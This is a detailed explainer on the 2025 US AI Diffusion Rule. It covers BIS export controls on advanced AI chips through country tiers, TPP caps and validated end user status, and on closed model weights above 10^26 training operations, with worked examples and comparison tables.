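# The 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule: joint export controls on AI chips and model weights

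## Chips, model weights and US export law before January 2025

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or Diffusion Rule, was a US export regulation covering advanced AI chips and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of civilian and dual-use goods, published it on 15 January 2025. BIS's official summary, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), describes a revision of the existing controls on advanced chips and a new control on the weights of certain closed AI models. The revised chip controls capped the computing power that most countries could import. Commerce never enforced the rule, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026.

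The rule amended a body of export law that already existed, and most of its vocabulary comes from there.

### How US export control works

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, summarises the law in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the President, acting primarily through the Department of Commerce, to regulate exports of technologies and other items, along with some high-risk activities of US persons. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

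The core of the EAR is the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, in which the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods. 4A090 covers computers that contain such chips. The Diffusion Rule's entry for model weights was 4E091, in which the E stands for technology. Goods that match no entry usually don't need an export licence, but the EAR also restrict particular buyers (many of them on a blacklist called the Entity List) and particular uses, whatever the item.

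A listing restricts exports to certain destinations but does not ban them. The exporter must either apply to BIS for a licence or use a licence exception, which is a standing permission with conditions attached. One exception, Notified Advanced Computing, lets exporters ship some less powerful chips after notifying BIS.

BIS also announces in advance how it will review applications. Under a presumption of approval, it grants the licence unless it finds a reason to refuse. Refusal is the default under a presumption of denial, and case-by-case review has no default. The same licence requirement on the same chip can therefore be a formality or close to an embargo, depending on the review policy. BIS can change that policy without changing the chip's classification. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for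 China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

In US law, an export is any shipment or transmission out of the United States, including sending a controlled file to a colleague in Frankfurt. BIS's *Reexport* applies the same idea to movements from one foreign country to another, and BIS's *Transfer (in-country)* (2016) covers a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country. A server that goes from California to Kuala Lumpur, changes hands there and then travels on to Shenzhen has been exported, transferred in-country and reexported, and each step may need its own authorisation.

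Two further provisions matter for AI companies. Under the regulation's text at CustomsMobile (2016), releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so a company can export technology without sending it abroad. The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to foreign-made items that are the direct product of specified US technology or software, and to items made in a plant if the plant, or any essential piece of equipment in it, is such a product (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, relies on factories in Taiwan, so without this rule much of its output could go to buyers abroad without coming under US export law.

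The EAR generally do not cover technology and software that anyone can obtain, with a few exceptions, such as some encryption software. This matters for models whose developers publish the weights.

### Training, inference and the cost of a copy

The AI models at issue here consist of a large file of numbers, called weights, and a much smaller program that does arithmetic with them. Training sets the weights. The developer starts with random values, runs a very large amount of text or other data through the model, and after each batch adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. During inference, which follows training, the weights stay fixed and the chips use them to compute an answer to a user's question.

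Training a large AI model can take months on thousands of chips, but its weights can be copied in minutes, and whoever receives the copy gets the result without paying for the training. The Diffusion Rule's control on weights began at 10^26 operations of training compute. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a rated speed of about 990 trillion operations per second. If it sustains 40% of that speed, one chip would need around 8,000 years to reach 10^26 operations, and 30,000 chips would need a little over three months. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, is an 800-gigabyte file that fits on a single commercial storage drive and takes about eleven minutes to send over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection.

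They still need chips to use it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill ten of them (fewer if the holder compresses the weights, which usually reduces quality somewhat). Each answer takes far less compute than training. A rule of thumb for simple model designs is two operations per weight for each word fragment, so a thousand-fragment answer takes about 8 × 10^14 operations, roughly a hundred-billionth of the training compute above. A few servers are therefore enough for a handful of users, but a service for hundreds of millions of people needs a very large number of them.

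The developer of a closed-weight model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, keeps the weights on servers that it or a cloud company controls, and customers send in text and get text back. With an open-weight model, such as those in Meta's Llama series, anyone may download the weights, run them on their own machines and retrain them for new purposes. Once the weights are published, the developer has no practical way to recall the copies. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the Diffusion Rule's new control did not cover models whose weights were freely available to the public.

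### Measuring a chip: total processing performance

BIS needed a single number for how powerful a chip is, and the one it uses is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation

The bit length is how many binary digits the chip uses for each number it handles. Multiplying by it corrects for a trade-off in chip design, since a processor can typically do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Without the correction a manufacturer could make the same chip look stronger or weaker by quoting a different format. For the H100:

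- at 16 bits, 989 trillion operations per second × 16 ≈ 15,800
- at 8 bits, 1,979 trillion operations per second × 8 ≈ 15,800

(Where the formats give different results, the highest one counts. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high, which depend on skipping zeros in the data, and TPP ignores those.)

TPP can be added across chips, so it can describe a data centre or a country's imports as well as a single processor. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, which rounds each H100 to 16,000 TPP. TPP measures a chip's arithmetic performance but not its memory speed, which often determines how fast inference runs.

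### The chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023

BIS released the first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. The controls imposed licence requirements on advanced chips, computers containing them and supercomputer projects in China, and restricted the equipment China would need to make such chips itself. BIS said that models trained on these chips could help design weapons of mass destruction and other advanced weapons, and could be used for high-tech surveillance.

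The 2022 rule caught a chip only if it was fast at arithmetic and also fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading products with slower links between chips, and sold them in China legally. In October 2023 BIS closed this off. National Law Review describes how the new rule dropped the speed of the links as a criterion, and from 17 November 2023 a TPP of 4,800 was enough on its own to bring a data-centre chip under control. (The H100 has more than three times that. Chips with lower scores could also qualify if they packed a lot of performance into a small area.)

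The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement for chips, which had applied to China and Macau, to several further groups of countries, among them Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. It set a presumption of approval for most buyers in the added countries, but a presumption of denial for Macau and for Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. A licence was now needed for chips delivered anywhere in the world to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, so a Chinese firm could no longer buy H100s freely through a subsidiary in, say, Singapore.

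BIS issued both as interim final rules, which take effect before the agency has answered public comments, and it later used the same form for the Diffusion Rule. Some commenters on the 2022 rule wanted prior consultation and longer notice, and one thought that only a few specialists could understand the text. BIS disagreed about the complexity but simplified some provisions. It conceded little on timing, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile supercomputer parts. That seems right about stockpiling, but the same argument would justify skipping consultation for almost any control on scarce goods.

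BIS revised the existing export controls again in December 2024 with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), but kept their basic design.

### What remained open by late 2024

Smuggling through third countries was the most obvious gap in the controls. Buyers in most of the world, including Malaysia and Singapore, still needed no licence for ordinary purchases of AI chips. Reexporting the chips from there to China did require one, but the people deciding whether to apply were outside the United States and had a strong incentive not to. Ansari's engineering survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), argues that the controls rely on someone being able to check who is using a chip after its sale and detect its diversion through another country, but provide no means of doing either. The survey does not estimate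 how many chips were diverted. BIS evidently continued to consider the problem serious, since it later named Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries as unacceptable diversion risks, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

Chinese companies could also use restricted chips without smuggling them. A company that could not buy an H100 in Malaysia could pay a Malaysian data centre for time on one. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was outside the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A&O Shearman confirms that Chinese companies were able to use restricted chips in this way, including in Southeast Asia. The gap existed because the law regulates the movement of items and computing time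 is a service, so a stricter list of chips would not have closed it.

The last gap was that no entry on the Commerce Control List named model weights. An American developer needed a licence to ship one H100 to Shanghai but generally needed none to send the weights of its best model there, unless the recipient or intended use was restricted for some other reason. Companies could therefore generally decide for themselves whether to send weights to China or store them on a server abroad. American developers of closed models had strong commercial reasons to keep their weights private, so the lack of a control did not mean that weights were flowing to China.

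### Dates after publication

- 15 January 2025: publication of the Diffusion Rule
- 13 May 2025: announced withdrawal
- 12 May 2026: GAO decision
- June 2026: BIS letters on AI models
- 19 November 2026: formal rescission

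## How the rule limited chips country by country

The October 2023 controls let buyers in most of the world order AI chips without a licence. The Diffusion Rule instead required exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any country, including Britain and Japan. Its other chip provisions set out who was exempt and how BIS would decide on applications.

The rule's text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), applied the license requirement to exports, reexports and in-country transfers "to or within any destination worldwide". The requirement covered the stronger chips in entry 3A090 and the computers built around them. Weaker chips, listed in paragraph b of the same entry, kept a narrower requirement that applied only to certain country groups. BIS also widened the foreign direct product rule so that the new requirement covered chips made abroad.

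FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives 15 May 2025 as the general compliance date, with a grace period until 16 June for goods already on their way. Commerce announced on 13 May, two days before the compliance date, that it was withdrawing the rule.

### Three groups of countries

Commentators call the groups tiers. The regulation lists the members of the first tier: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

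The list has 19 entries, including the United States. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts 18 "key allies and partners" because it leaves out the United States, and many commentators repeated that count. The United States is on its own list because several provisions depended on where a company had its headquarters, and American companies building abroad had to pass that test too.

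The third tier was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in Country Group D:5. The rule cited D:5 without listing its members, which may be why lawyers' summaries disagree about them. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) includes Nicaragua but not Burma or Cyprus, while Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) includes Burma and Cyprus but not Nicaragua. Both include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS kept its presumption of denial for all of these countries, whatever the quantity.

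Every other country fell into the second tier. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) gives the number as about 120. That looks low, because subtracting the other two groups from the 193 United Nations members leaves about 150.

According to Gibson Dunn, the drafters put a country in the first tier if they judged that it had measures against the diversion of advanced technology and an AI industry likely to serve the interests of the United States and its partners. The US government believed that second-tier countries had not yet adopted comparable controls on chips and computing power. Harithas (2025) points out in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that Poland, the Baltic states, Greece and Portugal were in the second tier despite belonging to NATO, and that India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland were in the same tier as Yemen. He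 infers that, unofficially, an ally also needed the institutions to enforce controls on reexports much as the United States does.

As in the 2023 rule, the limits depended on where a company and its ultimate parent were headquartered, as well as where the chips went. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* gives the example of Volvo, a Swedish carmaker that the rule would have treated as Chinese because its majority owner, Geely, is Chinese.

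### Shipments that needed no licence

BIS largely exempted first-tier countries from the new requirement through a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), which had no quantity limit. The buyer, its headquarters and its ultimate parent all had to be in first-tier countries, so a German subsidiary of an Indian company did not qualify.

The paperwork was fairly light. Each buyer signed one certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies outside the first tier without permission, and not to rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models. The exporter had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer was receiving chips with a combined 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s. One day after publishing the Diffusion Rule, BIS narrowed AIA in a supplementary rule. According to Perkins Coie, some chips, including those in 3A090.a, now qualified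 only if BIS had approved their designer or the designer met its criteria for an "authorized" designer.

Another exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM), protected the supply chain. Chips cross several borders before anyone uses them. For example, a factory in one country may make them and a plant in another may build them into servers. Under ACM, private companies outside the third tier could receive chips for development, production or storage if the final customers were also outside the third tier. The companies had to keep a record of the chips entering and leaving each facility and update it at least every six months. BIS did not count these chips against any country's cap. ACM did not cover chips for running AI models, and Gibson Dunn notes that it also excluded exports for training them.

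An older exception, Advanced Computing Authorized, allowed companies to ship most chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in gaming computers, to countries outside the third tier.

For second-tier buyers of data-centre chips, the route with the lowest limit was the Low Processing Performance (LPP) exception. It allowed each "ultimate consignee" 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of chip orders to fit under this limit, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations. LPP shipments did not count towards the country's cap.

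LPP did have a few conditions:

- The regulation defines the ultimate consignee as the ultimate parent company that owns the chips. A group with ten subsidiaries therefore had one allowance and not ten.
- The limit covered shipments from all sellers combined. The buyer had to certify that it was still below the limit and tell BIS when it reached it.
- Sellers had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, which is around 200 H100s.
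- The exception covered exports and reexports but not transfers within a country. Perkins Coie reads it as excluding sales through distributors, so a local reseller could not import a batch and divide it among small customers.

### The country allocation

A second-tier buyer that wanted more than this had to apply for a licence, which BIS would normally grant until the buyer's country had used up its allocation. Every second-tier country, from Iceland to India, had the same allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 combined, or about 50,000 H100s.

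BIS would keep a running total of the TPP that it licensed to each country, starting from zero at the beginning of 2025. Chips that arrived earlier did not count. The regulation describes the allocation as a "permitted cumulative installed base", which suggests that scrapping old chips might make room for new ones, but the counting method adds up licences and makes no deduction for chips that fail or wear out. (For the company caps discussed below, the text expressly excludes lost, failed and resold chips.)

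Once a country had used up its allocation, further applications fell under a "policy of denial". Gibson Dunn describes this in its summary table as a presumption of denial, which would leave applicants some room to argue for approval. The regulation's wording is stricter, and Perkins Coie takes it to mean that BIS would simply refuse. Harithas concludes that a country could then import no more chips until after 2027. That is right for ordinary licences, but the LPP exception and the company authorisations would have remained available.

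Companies could not easily reserve a share of the allocation. An application had to include a purchase order or an equivalent contract, which could be conditional on approval. BIS would generally license no more than the quantity in that order or contract. Licences for these chips would generally last one year instead of the usual four. The text contains no procedure for dividing an allocation among competing applicants, so early applicants would presumably have got most of it.

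A government could raise its country's allocation by signing an agreement with the United States. The White House describes these agreements as aligning the two countries' policies on export controls, technology security and clean energy. The regulation allowed an increase of "up to 100%", so an agreement could double the allocation to 1.58 billion TPP (about 100,000 H100s) but might raise it by less. No country was on the list of those with a higher allocation when the rule came out.

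### Validated end users

For larger projects, BIS adapted its validated end user programme. Under the programme, BIS approves companies in advance, and exporters can ship to their approved data centres without a licence for each order. BIS had opened it to data centres in October 2024, and the Diffusion Rule split it into national and universal versions. BIS specified that the owner of the chips should apply. If another company operated the chips, that company needed its own authorisation.

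**National status** was open to companies from any country outside the third tier, including the United States. A company had to apply separately for each country, and each authorisation capped the computing power the company could have installed there. The cap rose from 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025 to 5.064 billion at the start of 2027, and stayed at that level for the rest of that year.

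Each of these caps, divided by 15,825 (within rounding of an H100's score), gives a round number of chips. The first is exactly 40,000 H100s. The cap then rises by 20,000 a quarter until it reaches 120,000 in early 2026, and by 50,000 a quarter after that until it reaches 320,000. The drafters evidently chose numbers of H100s and then converted them to TPP. Gibson Dunn reports that BIS intended the caps to stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need.

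The company caps were separate from the country allocation of 50,000 chips, which applied to buyers that BIS had not vetted. Three approved companies could therefore each have installed 320,000 H100s' worth of chips in the same country by 2027, a combined total nearly twenty times what the country could import under ordinary licences. Descriptions of the rule as a cap of 50,000 chips per country omit this.

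The vetting was demanding. Harithas lists the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy as the reviewing agencies. An applicant had to show, among other things, that:

- it had no ties to the militaries or military intelligence services that US export rules restrict
- it no longer depended on advanced chips or advanced networking equipment from companies based in the third tier
- it could verify that its chips had stayed in the country, for instance from the time a signal took to travel between them and secure servers nearby
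- its data centres met FedRAMP High, the US government's security standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and had guards or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time

The company also had to give BIS a list of its customers, and an inventory of its chips twice a year. Other conditions governed the storage of model weights and the training of advanced models. Harithas expected the networking requirement to be costly, because many data centres in second-tier countries had installed Chinese equipment for its low price.

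The regulation is inconsistent about whether the host government had to be involved. Under one provision, assurances between governments "may be sought" before BIS grants national status. Under another, companies from outside the first tier are eligible only if their government has an arrangement with the United States, and BIS may revoke the status if either side cancels that arrangement. A cautious applicant would have had to assume that the arrangement was required.

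**Universal status** was only for companies with their headquarters and ultimate parent in the first tier. One approval covered data centres in both the first and second tiers, with no fixed cap on TPP. The limits were instead shares of the company's total AI computing power, counting all the advanced chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) gives three limits:

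- at least 75% of the total had to stay in first-tier countries
- no more than 7% could be in any one second-tier country
- a company with its headquarters in the United States had to keep at least 50% there

An American company with the equivalent of a million H100s could have put up to 70,000 in India and up to 250,000 across the second tier. It would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. The second tier's 25% share was enough for three countries to reach the 7% limit, with 4% left for others.

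Gibson Dunn found no precedent in the EAR for a rule on where a company must put its computing power. But the 75% and 50% limits may not have required companies to move much of it. Harithas, using SemiAnalysis data, estimated that more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity was already in the United States and more than three quarters was in the first tier. These figures cover the whole industry, so a particular company could still have been over a limit.

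BIS aimed to decide complete applications for universal status within 30 days, but the rule set no such target for national status. A company with universal status had to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a data centre in a new location.

The table lists the routes for sending data-centre chips to a second-tier country, from smallest to largest. It omits ACM because ACM did not allow anyone to run the chips.

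| Route | Who could use it | Limit | Counted against the country? | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPP exception | Any buyer without third-tier headquarters or parent | 26.9 million TPP per corporate group per year | No | Certificate from the buyer; direct shipment; notices to BIS |
| Ordinary licence | Same | 790 million TPP per country, 2025 to 2027 | Yes | Purchase order; delivery generally within one year |
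| Ordinary licence, with a government agreement | Same | Up to 1.58 billion TPP per country | Yes | Same, plus an agreement signed by the host government |
| National validated end user | Any company without third-tier headquarters or parent | 633 million TPP in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027, per company per country | No | Review by four agencies; security standards; no dependence on certain Chinese equipment; location checks |
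| Universal validated end user | Companies with first-tier headquarters and parent | 7% of the company's computing power per country; 25% across the second tier | No | Similar vetting; 180 days' notice of each new location |

### What a fixed cap buys as chips improve

Apart from the shares for universal validated end users, all these limits are amounts of TPP. A newer chip has more TPP, so the same cap covers fewer chips. Harithas converted the caps into two Nvidia products that were about to replace the H100 when the rule came out, the B200 and the GB300. His figures imply around 36,000 TPP for each B200 and 60,000 for each GB300. On that basis:

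| Cap | TPP | H100s | B200s | GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPP, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 | 450 |
| Country allocation | 790 million | 49,900 | 21,900 | 13,200 |
| Country allocation, doubled | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | 43,900 | 26,300 |
| National status, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 17,600 | 10,600 |
| National status, end of 2025 | 1.583 billion | 100,000 | 44,000 | 26,400 |
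| National status, end of 2026 | 4.273 billion | 270,000 | 118,700 | 71,200 |
| National status, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 | 140,700 | 84,400 |

Harithas cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that AI hardware performance doubles every 1.9 years. He concludes that a country's 50,000 H100s would be equivalent to about 6,400 of the chips on sale in 2027, but warns that gains in the next generations could be larger or smaller than this trend suggests.

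The cap allowed the same amount of computing as chips improved, though it covered fewer chips. By the measure BIS used, 13,200 GB300s do as much arithmetic as 49,900 H100s, and they should take less space and electricity to do it. The allocation shrank only relative to what everyone else had. If a leading American developer replaced 100,000 H100s with 100,000 GB300s, its computing power would almost quadruple, while that of a second-tier country at its limit would stay the same.

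That seems to have been the purpose, at least of the company caps, which BIS tied to the expected size of leading clusters and set to rise eightfold in two years. The country allocation had no such schedule. BIS and three other departments were to review later years' allocations annually, but the text gives no figures beyond 2027. The LPP allowance renewed every January, though it would have covered fewer chips each year. Universal status avoided this problem because a company that bought better chips for its data centres at home raised its total computing power, and therefore the amount it could install abroad.

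### An example: 60,000 H100s in Malaysia

Suppose that a cloud company wanted to install 60,000 H100s in Malaysia in the middle of 2025, under the rule as published. Malaysia was a second-tier country, and Harithas describes it as on track to become the third-largest in the world for data centres by 2026. At the price he uses, the order would cost about $1.5 billion. In TPP, it comes to:

60,000 × 15,825 = 949.5 million

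Three of the rule's license exceptions would not have worked for this order. Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) did not cover shipments to Malaysia, and Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) did not cover chips that the buyer meant to run. Low Processing Performance (LPP) would have allowed 1,700 chips a year, so filling the order would have taken 35 years. Setting up more subsidiaries would not have helped, because they all shared the parent's allowance.

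The order exceeded Malaysia's entire allocation by about 160 million TPP, or 10,000 H100s, so BIS would have refused an ordinary licence for at least part of it, even if no other buyer in Malaysia had received one since January. The full allocation plus three years of LPP shipments comes to about 55,000 H100s, which is still less than the order.

Read literally, the rule might have let an American company build in Malaysia on an ordinary licence regardless of the country's allocation. One paragraph of the review policy gives a presumption of approval to applications for exports to first-tier countries "or to entities headquartered in" them. BIS evidently did not intend to exempt American companies from the allocation. It stated in its published answers to questions that any chips licensed to a company without validated status count against the host country's allocation, and its press release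 applies the policy of denial to the country as a whole.

**A licence after a government agreement.** If Malaysia had signed an agreement and received the full increase, its allocation would have been 1.58 billion TPP. That would have covered the order if other buyers had taken no more than about 630 million TPP (40,000 H100s). The company would have needed a purchase order and would generally have had a year to get the chips delivered. It could have lobbied for an agreement, but only the government could have signed one. The project would have used 60% of the country's allocation until the end of 2027.

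**National validated end user status.** The cap for the second quarter of 2025 was 949.5 million TPP, just enough for 60,000 H100s, and there would have been room for 40,000 more by the end of the year. Other companies' orders would not have mattered. This status was the most promising route for a Malaysian or Singaporean company, and for most American ones. The company would have had to pass the four-agency review, remove the prohibited Chinese equipment, show that it could verify where its chips were and commit to the security standards. The main parts of those standards had to be in place by 15 January 2026. A company from outside the first tier might also have needed its own government to reach an arrangement with Washington.

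**Universal validated end user status.** A Malaysian company could not apply. An American one could, but 60,000 H100s had to be no more than 7% of its total:

60,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 857,000

It therefore needed the equivalent of at least 857,000 H100s worldwide, including the new ones, with about 429,000 in the United States and 643,000 in the first tier as a whole. Only the very largest cloud companies could have expected to own that many. A company with 400,000 could have put 28,000 in Malaysia. On the regulation's wording, it could not have made up the difference with ordinary licences, because the 7% applied to all the chips it owned, not just those it received under universal status. Such a company would have done better with national status, even though it was American.

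If the company had wanted the same number of newer chips, 60,000 B200s would have amounted to 2.16 billion TPP, more than even a doubled country allocation. A company with national status would have had to wait until the second quarter of 2026 to install them all. For 60,000 GB300s, which amount to 3.6 billion TPP, it would have had to wait until the fourth quarter of that year.

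## How the rule controlled the weights of advanced closed models

BIS controlled model weights according to who would hold a copy, where they would keep it and how well they would guard it. Quantity limits like those on chips would have made little sense for weights, since anyone who has one copy can make more. BIS set the weight controls through ECCN 4E091, a new entry on the Commerce Control List, and related provisions elsewhere in the EAR. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* describes these as the first export controls on AI model weights.

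### What ECCN 4E091 covered

The entry in the Federal Register is a single line: "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations.'" Parameters are the values that a model learns in training, so the entry covered the weights but not the program code or the training data. BIS used training compute, the number of operations, as a rough measure of what a model can do, and left open the option of adopting a better measure later.

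The distinction between closed and open models comes from two notes to the entry, not from the line itself. The notes exclude published weights and some other models.

### Counting the operations

A technical note explains the count with a very simple model, a single layer with N weights. When a piece of data passes forward through the layer, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights, takes 4N. Each piece of data therefore costs 6N operations, and for D pieces of data:

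training operations = 6 × N × D

For a language model, D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Developers widely use the formula, though it is only approximate for real models, which have many layers of different kinds.

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of the open-weight models that Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights. Meta reported training it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

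6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is 38% of the threshold. A closed model of the same size would have reached 10^26 only with about 41 trillion tokens.

Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025 without publishing the weights, was probably above the threshold. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that its training took between 4 and 5 × 10^26 operations. xAI did not publish the numbers needed for the formula, but outsiders can also estimate training compute from the chips. xAI had a cluster of roughly 100,000 H100s, which would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in three months at 40% of their rated speed. Even if that estimate were twice the true figure, Grok 3 would still be over the threshold.

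The count included fine-tuning and any other training after the main run, but not collecting and selecting the training data. Unlike TPP, it was not adjusted for bit length, so a developer could not have lowered the count by training with 8-bit numbers.

Another technical note covered training models on text written by other models, an increasingly common practice. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it too.

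Suppose a company trained a new model with 5 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on unpublished text from its own closed model, which had taken 8 × 10^25 to train. Neither figure reaches the threshold, but the new model's count would include both, so it would be at least 1.3 × 10^26 and 4E091 would cover the model. If the text had come from Llama 3.1 405B, the company would have added only the operations used to generate it. At two operations per weight for each token, a trillion tokens would add about 8 × 10^23, less than 1% of the threshold.

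This had a large effect on distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. If the large model was closed and had taken more than 10^26 operations to train, the small one would usually have been covered too, however few operations its own training took. If several closed models had supplied the data, the developer added the training operations of only the largest, and did not have to count any operation twice. The note gives no method for a developer that pays for access to another company's closed model and does not know how much compute was used to train it.

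### Published models and their derivatives

4E091 did not apply to published weights, whatever the model's training compute. An American company would have needed a licence to send a covered model's weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to post them publicly online. BIS reasoned that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being. When it issued the rule, it also knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

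People who download an open model often train it further and keep the result private. The entry did not control these derivatives unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the "training 'operations' defined in Note 2", whichever was higher. The percentage presumably refers to the training of the original model, but the entry has two notes numbered 2, and only one of them defines operations. BIS's introduction to the rule gives the fixed figure as 2 × 10^25, but BIS probably intended 2.5 × 10^25, which appears in the regulation itself and is exactly a quarter of 10^26.

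The allowance would rarely have mattered in early 2025, because 4E091 could cover a derivative only if its training took at least 10^26 operations in total. A company could have added 6 × 10^25 operations to Llama 3.1 405B, more than twice the allowance, and remained below that threshold. The allowance only helped with published models that had taken at least 7.5 × 10^25 operations to train.

### The rising threshold for closed models

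BIS saw little point in guarding a closed model if anyone could download a better one. The second note therefore excluded some closed models above 10^26. To apply it, an exporter had to find the most advanced published model, according to a combination of widely used benchmarks, and work out how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. If we call this number M, the entry covered a closed model only if:

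training operations ≥ the larger of 10^26 and M

M was below 10^26 in January 2025, so the note had no immediate effect. If someone had later published a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to match, the entry would no longer have covered closed models trained with fewer operations than that. The note applied regardless of who published the model, so a Chinese developer could have raised the threshold for American companies. The note also provides that better algorithms should not bring M back down.

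The note compares models by the number of operations used to train them, so it doesn't quite match BIS's introduction, which describes the exclusion as covering closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". A closed model trained inefficiently with 2 × 10^26 operations could have needed a licence despite being worse than the best open model, while an unusually efficient closed model could have been better than the best open one and needed none. A very capable open model that took little compute to train might not have raised the threshold.

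Exporters could classify their own models only by relying on existing guidance from BIS or existing technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. If neither existed, they had to ask BIS for a classification.

### Fine-tuned and compressed copies

Additional training could not take a closed model out of the entry, because it only added to the count of training operations. Compression makes a model's file smaller without new training, most commonly through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. For models trained abroad, the entry explicitly includes versions modified by fine-tuning, quantization or other techniques. The regulation has no equivalent sentence for models trained in the United States, but compressed versions of those models would presumably have been covered too, since they still hold the parameters of a model trained with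 10^26 operations.

### The licence requirement

Exporters needed a licence to send covered weights to any country, or to transfer them within a foreign country. As reproduced by AGORA, the regulation set a presumption of denial whenever the recipient had its headquarters or ultimate parent outside the first tier. The rule allocated chips by country but had no equivalent allocation for weights. A company in India or Poland could have bought thousands of chips, but it faced the same presumption of denial for covered weights as a company in China.

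BIS's introduction describes the review policy in two inconsistent ways, neither of which appears in the regulation. One passage applies the presumption of denial to every application, and another gives first-tier destinations a presumption of approval.

BIS required no licence for deemed exports to permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the first tier or with an ultimate parent there, whatever the employees' nationality. An American developer could therefore let a foreign engineer on its permanent staff work with the weights in its San Francisco office.

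### The exception for first-tier companies

The only licence exception for weights was Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). For weights, but not for chips, it also let first-tier companies use facilities in the second tier. An American developer could have kept a copy of its weights in Malaysia to serve customers nearby. BIS thought American companies might need this to compete abroad.

| Recipient's headquarters and ultimate parent | Copy kept in the first tier | Copy kept in the second tier | Copy kept in the third tier |
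|---|---|---|---|
| First tier | No licence if the facility met the storage conditions | No licence if the facility met the storage conditions | Licence needed |
| Second or third tier | Licence needed; presumption of denial | Licence needed; presumption of denial | Licence needed; presumption of denial |

(The table leaves out copies that stayed in the United States, because keeping them there involved no export.)

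Read literally, the exception required either a company's headquarters or its ultimate parent to be in the first tier, so the German subsidiary of a Chinese company would have qualified. BIS's introduction to the rule excludes such a subsidiary, and a careful exporter would have followed the introduction.

The storage conditions applied in both the United Kingdom and Malaysia. They came from paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of supplement no. 10 to part 748, which lists the security standards BIS wrote for validated end users. A facility had to meet them by 15 January 2026, even if its owner was not a validated end user.

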